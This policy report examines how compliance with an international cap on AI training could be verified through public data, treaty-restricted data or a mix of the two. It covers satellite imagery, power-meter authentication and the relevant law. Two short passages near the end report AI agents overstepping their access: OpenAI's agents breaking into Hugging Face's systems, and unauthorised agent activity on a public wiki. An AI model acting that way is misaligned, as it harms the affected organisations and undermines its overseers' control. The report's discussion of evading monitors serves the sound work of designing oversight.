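Planet restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Planet's restricted area included the Gulf states, so analysts watching the Emirati data centre at Ajman would have lost one of their most frequent sources of images.

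They would have had alternatives, since journalists bought images from Airbus and used free ones from the European Space Agency. A government therefore can't easily shut open monitoring down, but it can pressure a few companies and make the coverage worse just when people most want to check its claims.

### Which data could be public?

A tiered mix has to treat each kind of data separately. This would be a reasonable starting point:

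| Data | Who could see it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site lists | Public, except perhaps for military sites | Outsiders can look for sites that are missing |
| Chip totals | Rounded national totals public once a year, serial numbers restricted | Outsiders can check whether the total is plausible |
| Power use | Secretariat immediately, public after about two weeks | A delay hides current activity but leaves time to act |
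| Telemetry | Public from volunteers, restricted elsewhere | It can reveal details of a developer's work |
| Workload records | Sealed computers only | They include the code, the training data and the model |
| Findings | Verdict and level of confidence public, sensitive methods restricted | Other states need to know whether the treaty works |

The case for publishing site lists is the strongest. Analysts and members of the public who find a large AI data centre can check whether it was declared only if the list is public.

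Rounded chip totals would be less useful for detection, because a total rounded to the nearest 100,000 can be off by up to 50,000, more than the whole example cluster. But they would show whether a country's declaration was anywhere near outside estimates, such as the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk reports for China.

Power data is the hardest to classify as open or treaty-controlled. If it were published after 14 days, outsiders would see the start of the example run with 76 days to go. That would be 31 days before the run reached 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the point at which Baker and colleagues' safety margin would trigger a check. With a 45-day delay, outsiders would see the start only when the run reached that point. Developers would still dislike the shorter delay because competitors would learn about a big run long before the finished model came out. At Colossus 2, the whole site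 could finish such a run in two days, so public readings delayed by even a week would come too late to serve as a warning, though they would still be useful as a record.

Telemetry and workload records should stay restricted because outsiders would gain relatively little from them compared with what the developer could lose.

Whether the secretariat should publish its findings is the question most worth debating. If it published nothing, the rest of the world would have to assume that silence meant compliance. But published findings can also reveal secrets, as the example cluster will show.

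### Three proposals

Krawec reviewed 24 of the IAEA's verification tools and suggested how to adapt several of them to AI. One adaptation would be a public version of the agency's open-source database. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures and shipping records for computing hardware, then tag each item by country, company, model and hardware type. Krawec rates this highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any state or developer, though its coverage would be incomplete.

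Krawec also proposes confidential hardware inventories, in which a data-centre operator would list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. She rates these as much less feasible because someone would need the power to demand them. Voluntary public reports by developers, for example on their use of computation, fall in between.

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would help. The database would mostly organise information that a diligent outsider can already find. The inventories would supply the number of chips at each site, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Unlike the IAEA's internal database, a public one would also let a state with a secret cluster check every day whether anyone had noticed it.

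Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a larger system, the Global AI Monitoring Network. It would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with telemetry from volunteers. An anomaly could automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

They don't specify who could read the data. Grid and export totals could probably be public, but patterns of cloud use might expose individual customers' business. A cheater who knew the exact threshold that triggers an inspection could stay just below it, but if the threshold were secret, an inspected state might suspect the secretariat of inventing the anomaly. One compromise would be to publish a list of past triggers with the reasons for each.

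The Open Compute Verification Observatory, proposed in a draft posted online, is the most modest of the three. Publicly funded computing centres would publish telemetry from their chips, labelled to show whether the chips were training a model, serving users or doing something else. The draft suggests starting with Alps, the Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips on which the Apertus team trained its model. Other centres could join later and add readings from power sensors and network taps.

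The draft takes its inspiration from a roughly week-long outage of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, in July 2019. Officials released little information, so volunteers built a network of receivers within about two months to monitor the satellites in public. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. AI chips don't broadcast their telemetry, so the Observatory would need each operator's cooperation.

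One objection to a voluntary scheme, raised in the draft itself, is that the volunteers would be the parties nobody worries about. A Swiss university, for example, is unlikely to be secretly racing to build superintelligence. The scheme might even do harm if companies joined it to look cooperative and then argued that stricter checks were unnecessary.

The draft's reply is that the Observatory would give researchers a public record of what large clusters look like in operation, and some practice in working together to measure them, rather than try to catch cheats. This is a good reply, because the tests of detection methods have been very small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips, and Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the power data for a whole data centre. Labelled data from 10,000 chips would help show whether those results hold at scale.

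Cheats could also use the published data to practise disguising their training runs. But independent researchers would probably gain more from it than cheats would, because a state with a secret cluster could record its own chips, and researchers have no such cluster. The worry that companies could use the scheme as cover is harder to answer, and the Observatory would be sensible to state plainly that taking part proves nothing about a company's other clusters.

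### Harmless data that reveal secrets together

Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, argues that even very limited releases of treaty data could reveal a lot over time, which is a problem for any tiered mix of controlled and open data. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare all large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat checks records of chip use. A series of the secretariat's summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Anyone could combine these with satellite images, power data, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model is due.

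Suppose the secretariat announces each month how many training runs it has checked at one company. Over six months the counts are 6, 5, 6, 1, 1 and 1, while public readings show steady power use of 45 megawatts. The company has probably stopped experimenting and started one large run. If it then advertises for staff to launch a product in Japan, its competitors can make a good guess about its plans.

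Chip totals can leak information in a similar way. Suppose a country updates its total every quarter, and the latest figure is 100,000 higher. Satellite images show that only one large data centre opened that quarter, with an estimated power of 200 megawatts. Dividing that power by the 100,000 added chips gives 2 kilowatts per chip, compared with 1.4 for the example's H100s, which suggests a newer type. The treaty total would therefore help identify the type of chip, which was the weak point in Epoch AI's calculation for Omaha.

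Publishing totals only once a year would help, since more sites would open between updates. Combining several companies into one figure helps less, because if a country has only two large developers, each can subtract its own chips from the national total and learn how many the other has.

Daley thinks these leaks could make a treaty harder to sustain. A state that fears what others might infer will release less data. The other side will then be less sure that the state is complying and will ask for more access, which increases the first state's fear. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle. The parties also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from data stored today. A treaty can require the secretariat to delete old records, but nobody can delete every copy of an open file that thousands of people have downloaded.

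This is a strong argument against deciding about each dataset separately. It is a weaker argument against publication itself, because the rival government would receive much of the same information under the treaty and would also have its own satellites and spies. Publication mainly gives the information to others, including competing companies and governments outside the treaty. Open data may also ease some disputes. For example, if anyone can see that a field is still empty, the parties don't need to argue about inspecting it.

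Daley's own remedy is "filterability", which would require the designers of a monitoring system to state what it could reveal beyond whether a state is complying. They would test this against repeated questions and other sources of data, and let the inspected state check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. For the chip totals above, the testers would try to work out each site's capacity from the proposed figures and a year of satellite images. If they succeeded, the secretariat would round the figures further or publish them later.

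Nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty. Daley points to recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says this work doesn't show that a full system could withstand a hostile state. He also accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

### Would public site lists help attackers?

Data centres became military targets in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that an attack a month later damaged an Oracle site in Dubai, and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

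Keeping the address of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi secret wouldn't have protected it much. On 3 April, an Iranian general published a video that used satellite images to threaten the campus (Small Wars Journal, *Iran's Stargate Threat*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, the on-screen text claimed that nothing stays hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google".

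Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports, citing leaked military documents, that Iran bought its own Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch American bases. China's foreign ministry has rejected reports linking Chinese commercial satellites to Iranian strikes. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies. A public list would therefore give a state like Iran little information it couldn't get anyway, though it might help a small armed group or a lone saboteur.

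Delaying publication wouldn't solve this problem. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay was enough to stop enemies from using satellite images for targeting. That makes sense for troops and ships, which move, but a data centre is still in the same place two weeks later. A delay only protects information that goes out of date, such as what the chips are working on.

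Publishing a site's equipment layout may be more dangerous than publishing its address. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, the same equipment that analysts count to estimate a site's capacity. A public register could give the location and total power without a labelled plan of the equipment, but sceptical readers would then have to find and count the cooling fans themselves to check the power figure.

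### Faked images

Public evidence can also be forged. The OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026) reports that fake satellite images exaggerated the effects of military strikes in several cases in 2025. It adds that some important satellites send signals without authentication, so an attacker could interfere with the data before it is turned into an image. In a dispute over AI training, a forger might add cooling towers to an image of an ordinary warehouse or remove them from an image of a real data centre.

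Comparing independent sources is the best defence. After Iran released images of more than 100 strikes on facilities used by the United States and its partners, the Washington Post checked them against older pictures from Planet and blurrier ones from the European Space Agency. The images appeared to be genuine. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the newspaper eventually counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, including ten that appeared in Planet's pictures but not in Iran's.

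That method is less reliable for small details. The free European images are too coarse to show fans, so a forgery that changed only the cooling equipment would pass the check. The secretariat could compare a public image with its own sharper one and announce whether they agree, without releasing its own. Signatures added when the satellite takes the image would also help.

### The 45-megawatt site under a tiered mix

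With a tiered mix, the secretariat would receive the power readings immediately, detect the pattern of training on the first day and compare it with the operator's declaration. The university group would get the same readings two weeks later and publish a warning on about day 15. If the secretariat had missed the signal, or a party had persuaded it to ignore the signal, 75 days of the run would still remain.

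The secretariat then has to decide what to say, and a truthful answer could reveal what the operator declared. Announcing that the readings match the declaration would tell everyone that the operator declared a training run, and announcing a mismatch would tell them it declared something else. A competitor could exploit this by publishing alarms about any site it was curious about and waiting for the secretariat to respond.

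The secretariat could avoid most of this by saying only whether the site had broken the cap. It would then give the same answer for a site serving users as for one training a small permitted model. It could also issue statements about all sites on the same day each month, so that an alarm didn't produce a special reply. The public might have to wait up to a month, but the parties would hear at once.

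Suppose the operator can't produce data that matches the hashes, and other evidence confirms a forbidden run. The secretariat then announces a violation. People who distrust the secretariat can use the public power readings to confirm part of its case for themselves, namely that the site was training. The operator's code and model stay secret.

Suppose instead that the re-run confirms the operator's account that the model was small and permitted, and that someone had filled in a form wrongly. The secretariat announces that the site hasn't broken the cap, but the public readings still show weeks of training. To outsiders, this could easily look like a cover-up. A tiered mix therefore makes it easier for the public to believe the secretariat when it finds a violation than when it clears a site.

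Independent experts could narrow that gap, much as NORSAR did in the dispute over Lop Nur. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearance or the trust of both sides handle sensitive assessments of verification methods. It would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. A similar panel could review the secretariat's work on the 45-megawatt site. A government that distrusted the panel as well would have only the power readings, from which it could tell that the site trained a model but not which one.

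## What law would each option need?

Each step in the 45-megawatt site example depended on a legal duty. The operator had to declare its work, the utility had to publish its power readings, and the secretariat had to keep the operator's code secret. Few of these duties exist for AI training today. Treaty-controlled data would need a treaty and national laws to put it into effect. Open data would mainly need national disclosure laws, and several governments have already passed some.

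### Clauses for treaty-controlled data

Negotiators could take much of the wording from arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues did this in MIRI's draft agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Two of its clauses closely follow the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

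| Clause | Earlier treaties | MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members 30 days to declare their weapons and factories | Members list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, with chip serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days |
| Inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention: a right to request an inspection "of any facility or location" | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |
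| Confidentiality | IAEA safeguards: "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" | Similar wording, and inspectors may not take data out of a training site |
| Satellites | ABM Treaty: "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" | Nearly the same words |
| Concealment | ABM Treaty: no "deliberate concealment measures" | Nearly the same words, plus a ban on splitting up clusters to keep them off the list |

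The draft sets much stricter limits than the cap in this report's example. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the example run, and a state has to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The state's report must contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing.

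Negotiators could raise these numbers without changing the clauses. The list of clusters starts at 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same reasoning would leave clusters of up to 1,600 chips off the list.

A treaty could also require declarations without setting a cap, as in the agreement Daley imagines. Each side would give up less than under a cap and still get a warning of what the other is doing. But a state that expected a decisive advantage from a large lead would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

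### Where the draft would need more work

The draft's inspection clause has a serious weakness because it requires an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would let either country insist on an inspection.

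The confidentiality clauses also seem to conflict. The draft's secretariat can demand copies of a model during training and must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so the Chinese government could receive an American company's model. Another article bars states from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, but it belongs to the rules on testing models, and the draft doesn't state which article takes priority. The simplest solution would be for the secretariat to rely on the sealed computers described earlier and never receive the model.

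Penalties for leaks are weak. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff can face criminal penalties for leaks, but their own draft only asks the secretariat to take precautions with state and commercial secrets, though it does treat exposing a whistleblower's identity as a violation. International officials often have immunity from national courts, so a treaty has to provide for waiving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its director-general to waive immunity after a serious breach, but it also frees the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. An AI company whose model might be worth billions of dollars would probably want compensation for a leak as well as penalties.

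A state could also join, collect data for a few years and leave. The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and give up its large clusters, but not the data it has received. The draft could easily add a duty to delete that data, but compliance would be almost impossible to check, which is another reason to share as little data as possible.

The ban on concealment also needs to define concealment. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but Amazon presumably didn't design it that way to hide anything from satellites. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting each side continue its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The same exception would let Amazon keep its usual design, but a state that started putting roofs over its cooling towers would have to explain why.

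Finally, the draft's article on the secretariat's tests of AI models lets the secretariat give the public detailed information only if the director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A tiered mix would need a broader rule, under which the secretariat routinely published its verdicts on sites like the 45-megawatt one.

### How would a state bind its companies?

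Treaties bind governments, and most large AI clusters belong to companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, but Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that it can't make a company in San Francisco submit its tests of an AI model for outside review. Only a government with authority over the company can do that.

After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply it to American companies. An AI treaty would need a similar law, requiring companies to file declarations and admit inspectors. There is also precedent for permanent inspectors at private sites. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

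The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Under the 1998 law, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to get for a declared site. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the government has to show a judge probable cause to suspect a violation.

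The draft's 24-hour deadline would leave very little time for this, especially if the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service that refused to reveal its source. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring a licence for large clusters and making consent to inspections a condition of the licence.

**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If the government promises to keep a company's data confidential and then discloses it, the government may have to compensate the company. A law on AI declarations would therefore have to state from the beginning who may see the data, including any foreign inspectors.

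American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as a "deemed export", even inside the United States. If training code were controlled, a company might need a licence before a Chinese inspector could read it. China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty would have to settle whether a similar restriction applied to its inspectors.

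**Companies abroad.** Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for the part of the restricted research that happens under its authority, so all three would have to act, which works only if all three have joined. Daley also thinks a real US–Chinese agreement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. The draft's ban on supplying AI chips to countries outside the treaty is meant to close this gap, but a company could still use chips that were already there.

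### What does European law disclose?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to declare large training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* (text as amended in July 2026) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or it becomes known that it will. The example cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day of its 90-day run, so the Commission should receive the notice by day 23, or sooner if the developer had planned the whole run in advance.

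A secret project might not have to notify anyone, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion makes sense for a law about products, but a treaty would most need to cover models that a state never intended to sell.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore learn that a model is listed without seeing the notification. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the law to protect confidential business information, including source code.

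Part of Article 78 could be very useful for a treaty. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it well enough. An international secretariat isn't a foreign regulator, so the EU might have to extend this rule to cover one.

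Energy reporting is of limited help. A 2023 EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report and publish their annual energy use and other figures, except that business secrets need not be published. The EU also collects the figures in a database, but rules from 2024 keep the entries for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals for countries and the EU. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

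If the EU released the figures for each site, analysts could check estimates based on counting fans against them. Annual totals still couldn't show the one-second rhythm of training, so the university group in the example would need a new law requiring far more detailed readings.

### What do American state laws disclose?

Three American states have passed similar laws for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the size of the example run. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

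| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Developer has to file a disclosure statement with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
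| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

California passed SB 53 in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect in January (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amended version kept the 72-hour deadline but does not require independent audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

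The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its annual audits are the main difference from the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and the duty to write a safety framework start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Carahsoft, 2026), small amounts compared with the cost of a large training run.

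These laws make developers disclose much more about safety policies than about training runs. In California, large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every developer of a covered model has to publish a transparency report when it releases one. The law firm ZwillGen lists the report's required contents, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The list doesn't include the total FLOP, the number of chips or the site where they ran.

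The more sensitive information goes to the state. PolicyRisk reports that large developers in California have to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers can black out parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain why. Illinois exempts some sensitive information from freedom-of-information requests, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

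New York's filing rule looks most like a treaty declaration. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate such a model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially. The filings register developers, so they wouldn't show when a particular run started. But the state office decides what information the form requires and might be able to add questions about chips and sites.

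A treaty secretariat would still have trouble getting the restricted data. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the bodies with which California may share incident reports: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign or international body. The federal government could perhaps pass the reports on, but a federal law expressly allowing this would be much safer than relying on the states.

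### Who can withhold satellite images?

Open monitoring needs satellite images as well as documents, and no law guarantees that outsiders can buy the images. American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can, for national security reasons, order licence holders to limit what they collect or sell.

During the Iran war, the government asked all satellite companies to withhold images "voluntarily", according to a Planet email to customers quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark* (2026). Because Planet acted on a request, a newspaper that wanted the images had no government order to challenge in court.

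Companies can also restrict images on their own. Vantor told Reuters that the government hadn't contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). But Vantor had long reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts and was already doing so in parts of the Middle East. Its controls can limit who orders new images or buys old ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating.

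Governments can also buy the images. In late 2001, the United States bought exclusive rights to pictures of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the leading commercial imaging satellite.

The satellite clause in MIRI's draft wouldn't have prevented any of this, because it protects only the satellites and sensors that the treaty's members use for verification, and newspapers and universities aren't members. A treaty that relied on open data would also need each government to promise not to restrict commercial images of declared AI sites.

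Governments would insist on an exception for war. The treaty could require them to announce the area and dates of each restriction, which would expire after 30 days unless they publicly renewed it. It could also guarantee that the secretariat kept receiving images while a restriction was in force. These rules would not oblige private companies to sell to everyone, so the secretariat should sign long contracts with suppliers in several countries.

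### Which rules exist and which are missing?

| Legal rule | Restricted data only | Open data only | Tiered mix | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration of large training runs | Needed | Needed, in public | Needed | Partly exists: EU notification, with gaps for models that never reach the market |
| Lists of clusters and chips | Needed | Needed, in public | Needed, partly in public | Missing |
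| Inspectors' access to company sites | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Missing for AI, exists for chemical weapons |
| Confidentiality, with penalties for leaks | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Partly exists: EU duty of confidentiality, but no rules for a treaty secretariat |
| Permission to share company data with an international body | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Partly exists: the EU can share with foreign regulators |
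| Publication of each site's power use | Not needed | Needed | Needed, with a delay | Partly exists: annual EU figures, except for business secrets |
| Publication of the secretariat's verdicts | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Missing |
| Protection for government satellites | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Missing for AI, but earlier treaties supply the wording |
| Protection for commercial images | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Missing |

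## How would the data be authenticated and shared?

A law can require a utility to share a site's power readings, but the people who use those readings still need to know that nobody has altered them. Suppose the meter at the 45-megawatt site records 45.1 megawatts half a second after noon. The secretariat should receive that reading within seconds and the public two weeks later, and both should be able to check that it is genuine.

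### From the meter to the analyst

The meter first signs the reading with a private key. The signature also covers the time, the meter's identity and a running number, so a deleted reading leaves a gap in the numbering.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied this problem for the test-ban network in the 1990s. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many parties. Mukhortova's poster on test-ban inspections compares signatures with the main alternative, a code that the sender and recipient both compute from a shared secret. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge one. If a meter in China shared its secret with the United States, the United States could invent a reading, and China could plausibly disown a real one. A signature is made with a private key that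 only the meter holds, and anyone with the public key can check it.

An operator with a copy of the private key could sign invented readings on a laptop. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* therefore proposed rules for creating and distributing keys in a way that users could trust. An AI meter could generate its key internally while both parties watched, and the secretariat could then issue a certificate linking the public key to that meter. Station operators in the test-ban network already do similar work. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes an April 2026 course on generating keys and installing certificates.

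A valid signature doesn't prove that the meter measured all the power, because an operator might run a second cable around the meter or interfere with the sensor. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos called for tamper protection around the sensors as well as signatures. He also wanted signatures on the commands sent to a station, since a forged command could do as much damage as a forged reading.

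Draelos also recommended a short-term archive at each station. At the AI site, the meter could group its readings into one-minute batches of 120 and add the previous batch's hash to each new batch. Changing an old reading would then change every later hash, and anyone who had saved one of those hashes would notice.

The test-ban network uses GPS for its time stamps. AI monitoring would also need accurate time, because the secretariat may want to know whether several sites paused at the same moment. GPS signals can be faked, so the secretariat could also send the meter a fresh random number every minute to include in the next batch. This would show that the meter signed the batch after the number was generated and before the batch arrived, so nobody could resend last month's readings as new.

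According to CTBTO, its network has to deliver data within seconds over satellite and ground links. Each link has a target availability of between 99.5% and 99.95%. The lower figure allows about 44 hours of downtime a year, nearly as long as Colossus 2 would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The meter's archive could fill in the missing readings afterwards. A gap isn't proof of cheating, since past failures have had causes such as rodents eating cables, but a treaty would need to set how long a gap may last before inspectors visit.

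The amount of data is manageable. If each of 1,000 sites sent two 100-byte readings a second, the total would be about 17 gigabytes a day, compared with the more than 30 gigabytes a day that the test-ban network carries.

Software in Vienna first looks for signals at each station, then works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. An AI secretariat could similarly search each site for the training rhythm, then look for sites that pause together.

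Documents and code take much longer to review than power readings. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a third researcher had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A secretariat that collected more than its analysts could read would have the same problem.

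### What open data usually lacks

| | Treaty meter | Typical open data | What outsiders can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Signature made by the sensor | The publisher's word | Compare several providers |
| Storage | Linked hashes | A file that the publisher can replace | Keep dated copies in separate archives |
| Time | GPS plus fresh random numbers | A date on the file | Check shadows, weather or other images |
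| Analysis | Agreed procedure | Anything from full code to a caption | Repeat the work |

Comparing archived copies of an image reveals only changes made after the first copy was saved. If three archives save the same forged image, their copies will match. Comparing providers helps only if they own different sensors, because two websites that resell the same Airbus photograph are one source.

The secretariat could supply some of the missing steps itself at very little cost. It could publish a hash of each day's readings that evening and the readings themselves two weeks later. The hash wouldn't reveal the readings, because a day contains 172,800 of them and nobody could guess them all. Once the readings were published, anyone could use the hash to check that the secretariat hadn't edited them during the delay.

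### Making two tiers comparable

Public and restricted data are comparable only if they measure the same thing. The example site draws 45 megawatts including cooling. If the ratio of total to IT power were 1.2, an analyst counting only IT power would report 37.5 megawatts, and a reader might suspect that 7.5 megawatts was missing. A common data format therefore has to specify what each meter covers, as well as the units and the time zone.

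Calibration records should be public too. A meter that reads 3% low would miss about 1.35 megawatts at this site, enough to power 960 chips. Publishing its last test record reveals nothing about the operator's work. Outsiders also need recordings of known training and serving workloads, which the proposed Open Compute Verification Observatory could supply.

The secretariat should publish the exact version of its analysis program, along with a test file and the expected answer. A university that gets the expected answer on the test file knows its copy works. If the parties keep the alarm threshold secret, outsiders can still check the score the program gives each site.

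Delays and totals protect less than they seem to. Suppose the example site normally serves users at two-thirds of its capacity, drawing 30 megawatts, and then trains one model for 90 days at 45. The utility publishes only the energy used in each 30-day month:

| Month | Energy used (megawatt-hours) | Above normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21,600 | 0 |
| 2 | 21,600 | 0 |
| 3 | 25,200 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 32,400 | 10,800 |
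| 5 | 32,400 | 10,800 |
| 6 | 28,800 | 7,200 |

Training adds 15 megawatts of demand, or 360 megawatt-hours a day. The extra 3,600 megawatt-hours in month 3 therefore represent ten days of training, so the run began on day 21 of that month. The total excess is 32,400 megawatt-hours, so the run lasted 90 days. A competitor who also knew the number of chips could work out that the run used about 10^26 FLOP.

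Real demand is less regular, but if normal use varied by 5% from month to month, the estimated start would be off by about three days, which would matter little to a competitor. If the utility published the data for month 3 two weeks after the month ended, the run would still have 66 days to go.

Adding ten such sites together would hide which of them was training, but it might not hide that a run was taking place. If the sites varied independently, their combined total would typically vary by about 3,400 megawatt-hours, and a full month of training would add 10,800. The secretariat would have to test such totals against real data before deciding how many sites to combine.

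### Who gets the data, and who can use it?

The test-ban organisation aims to give all its members the same data at the same time. Timing would matter even more for AI, because a government that received the readings a day before its rival could warn its own companies or shape the public story first.

A government without analysts can make little use of its equal right to data. The organisation encourages each member to set up a national data centre, usually at an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. It offers states that can't easily do this training and a software package called "NDC in a box", which receives the data and helps staff analyse it. More than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres are now connected, but some signatories had no access in 2025.

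An AI version of the package could check signatures, run the detection program and compare a site's readings with its declaration, all on an ordinary computer. But re-running samples of training could take more than a thousand AI chips, so most states would have to trust somebody else's re-run or pay for a shared cluster. Full equality between the parties is therefore unlikely.

### Secret sources

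SLDinfo's *CTBT Verification Issues* (2012) points out that the test-ban network is meant to supplement states' own satellites and intelligence. An AI treaty would need the same combination of shared monitoring and national sources, and some of the best evidence would come from informants whom governments will not name.

The safest rule is to accept secret intelligence as a lead but not as the basis of a verdict. Suppose an informant tells a government that a warehouse holds 32,000 undeclared chips. The government gives the secretariat only the address. The secretariat then gathers its own evidence by buying a satellite image, asking the utility for power readings and requesting an inspection, so the accused state can examine and answer all the evidence in the final report.

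Even the address could expose the informant if only five people knew it. The secretariat could reduce this risk by checking the warehouse along with several randomly chosen sites. The rule also has a drawback, because a well-hidden violation might never produce evidence that anyone can show. A government could also invent a tip to send inspectors to a rival's military site, so the secretariat should record how often each state's leads are right.

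### When public and official findings disagree

Outsiders sometimes find what an organisation already knows but hasn't disclosed. In late August 2026, two researchers searching the open web without a tip-off found two months of unauthorised activity by AI agents on a public wiki. TNW reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public on 4 September.

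If a university published a finding that contradicted the secretariat's, three steps would usually locate the disagreement:

1. They compare hashes to see whether they used the same readings.
2. Each runs the other's program on those readings.
3. If the results now match, the remaining difference must come from restricted information, such as the operator's declaration, and an independent panel with access to it reviews the case.

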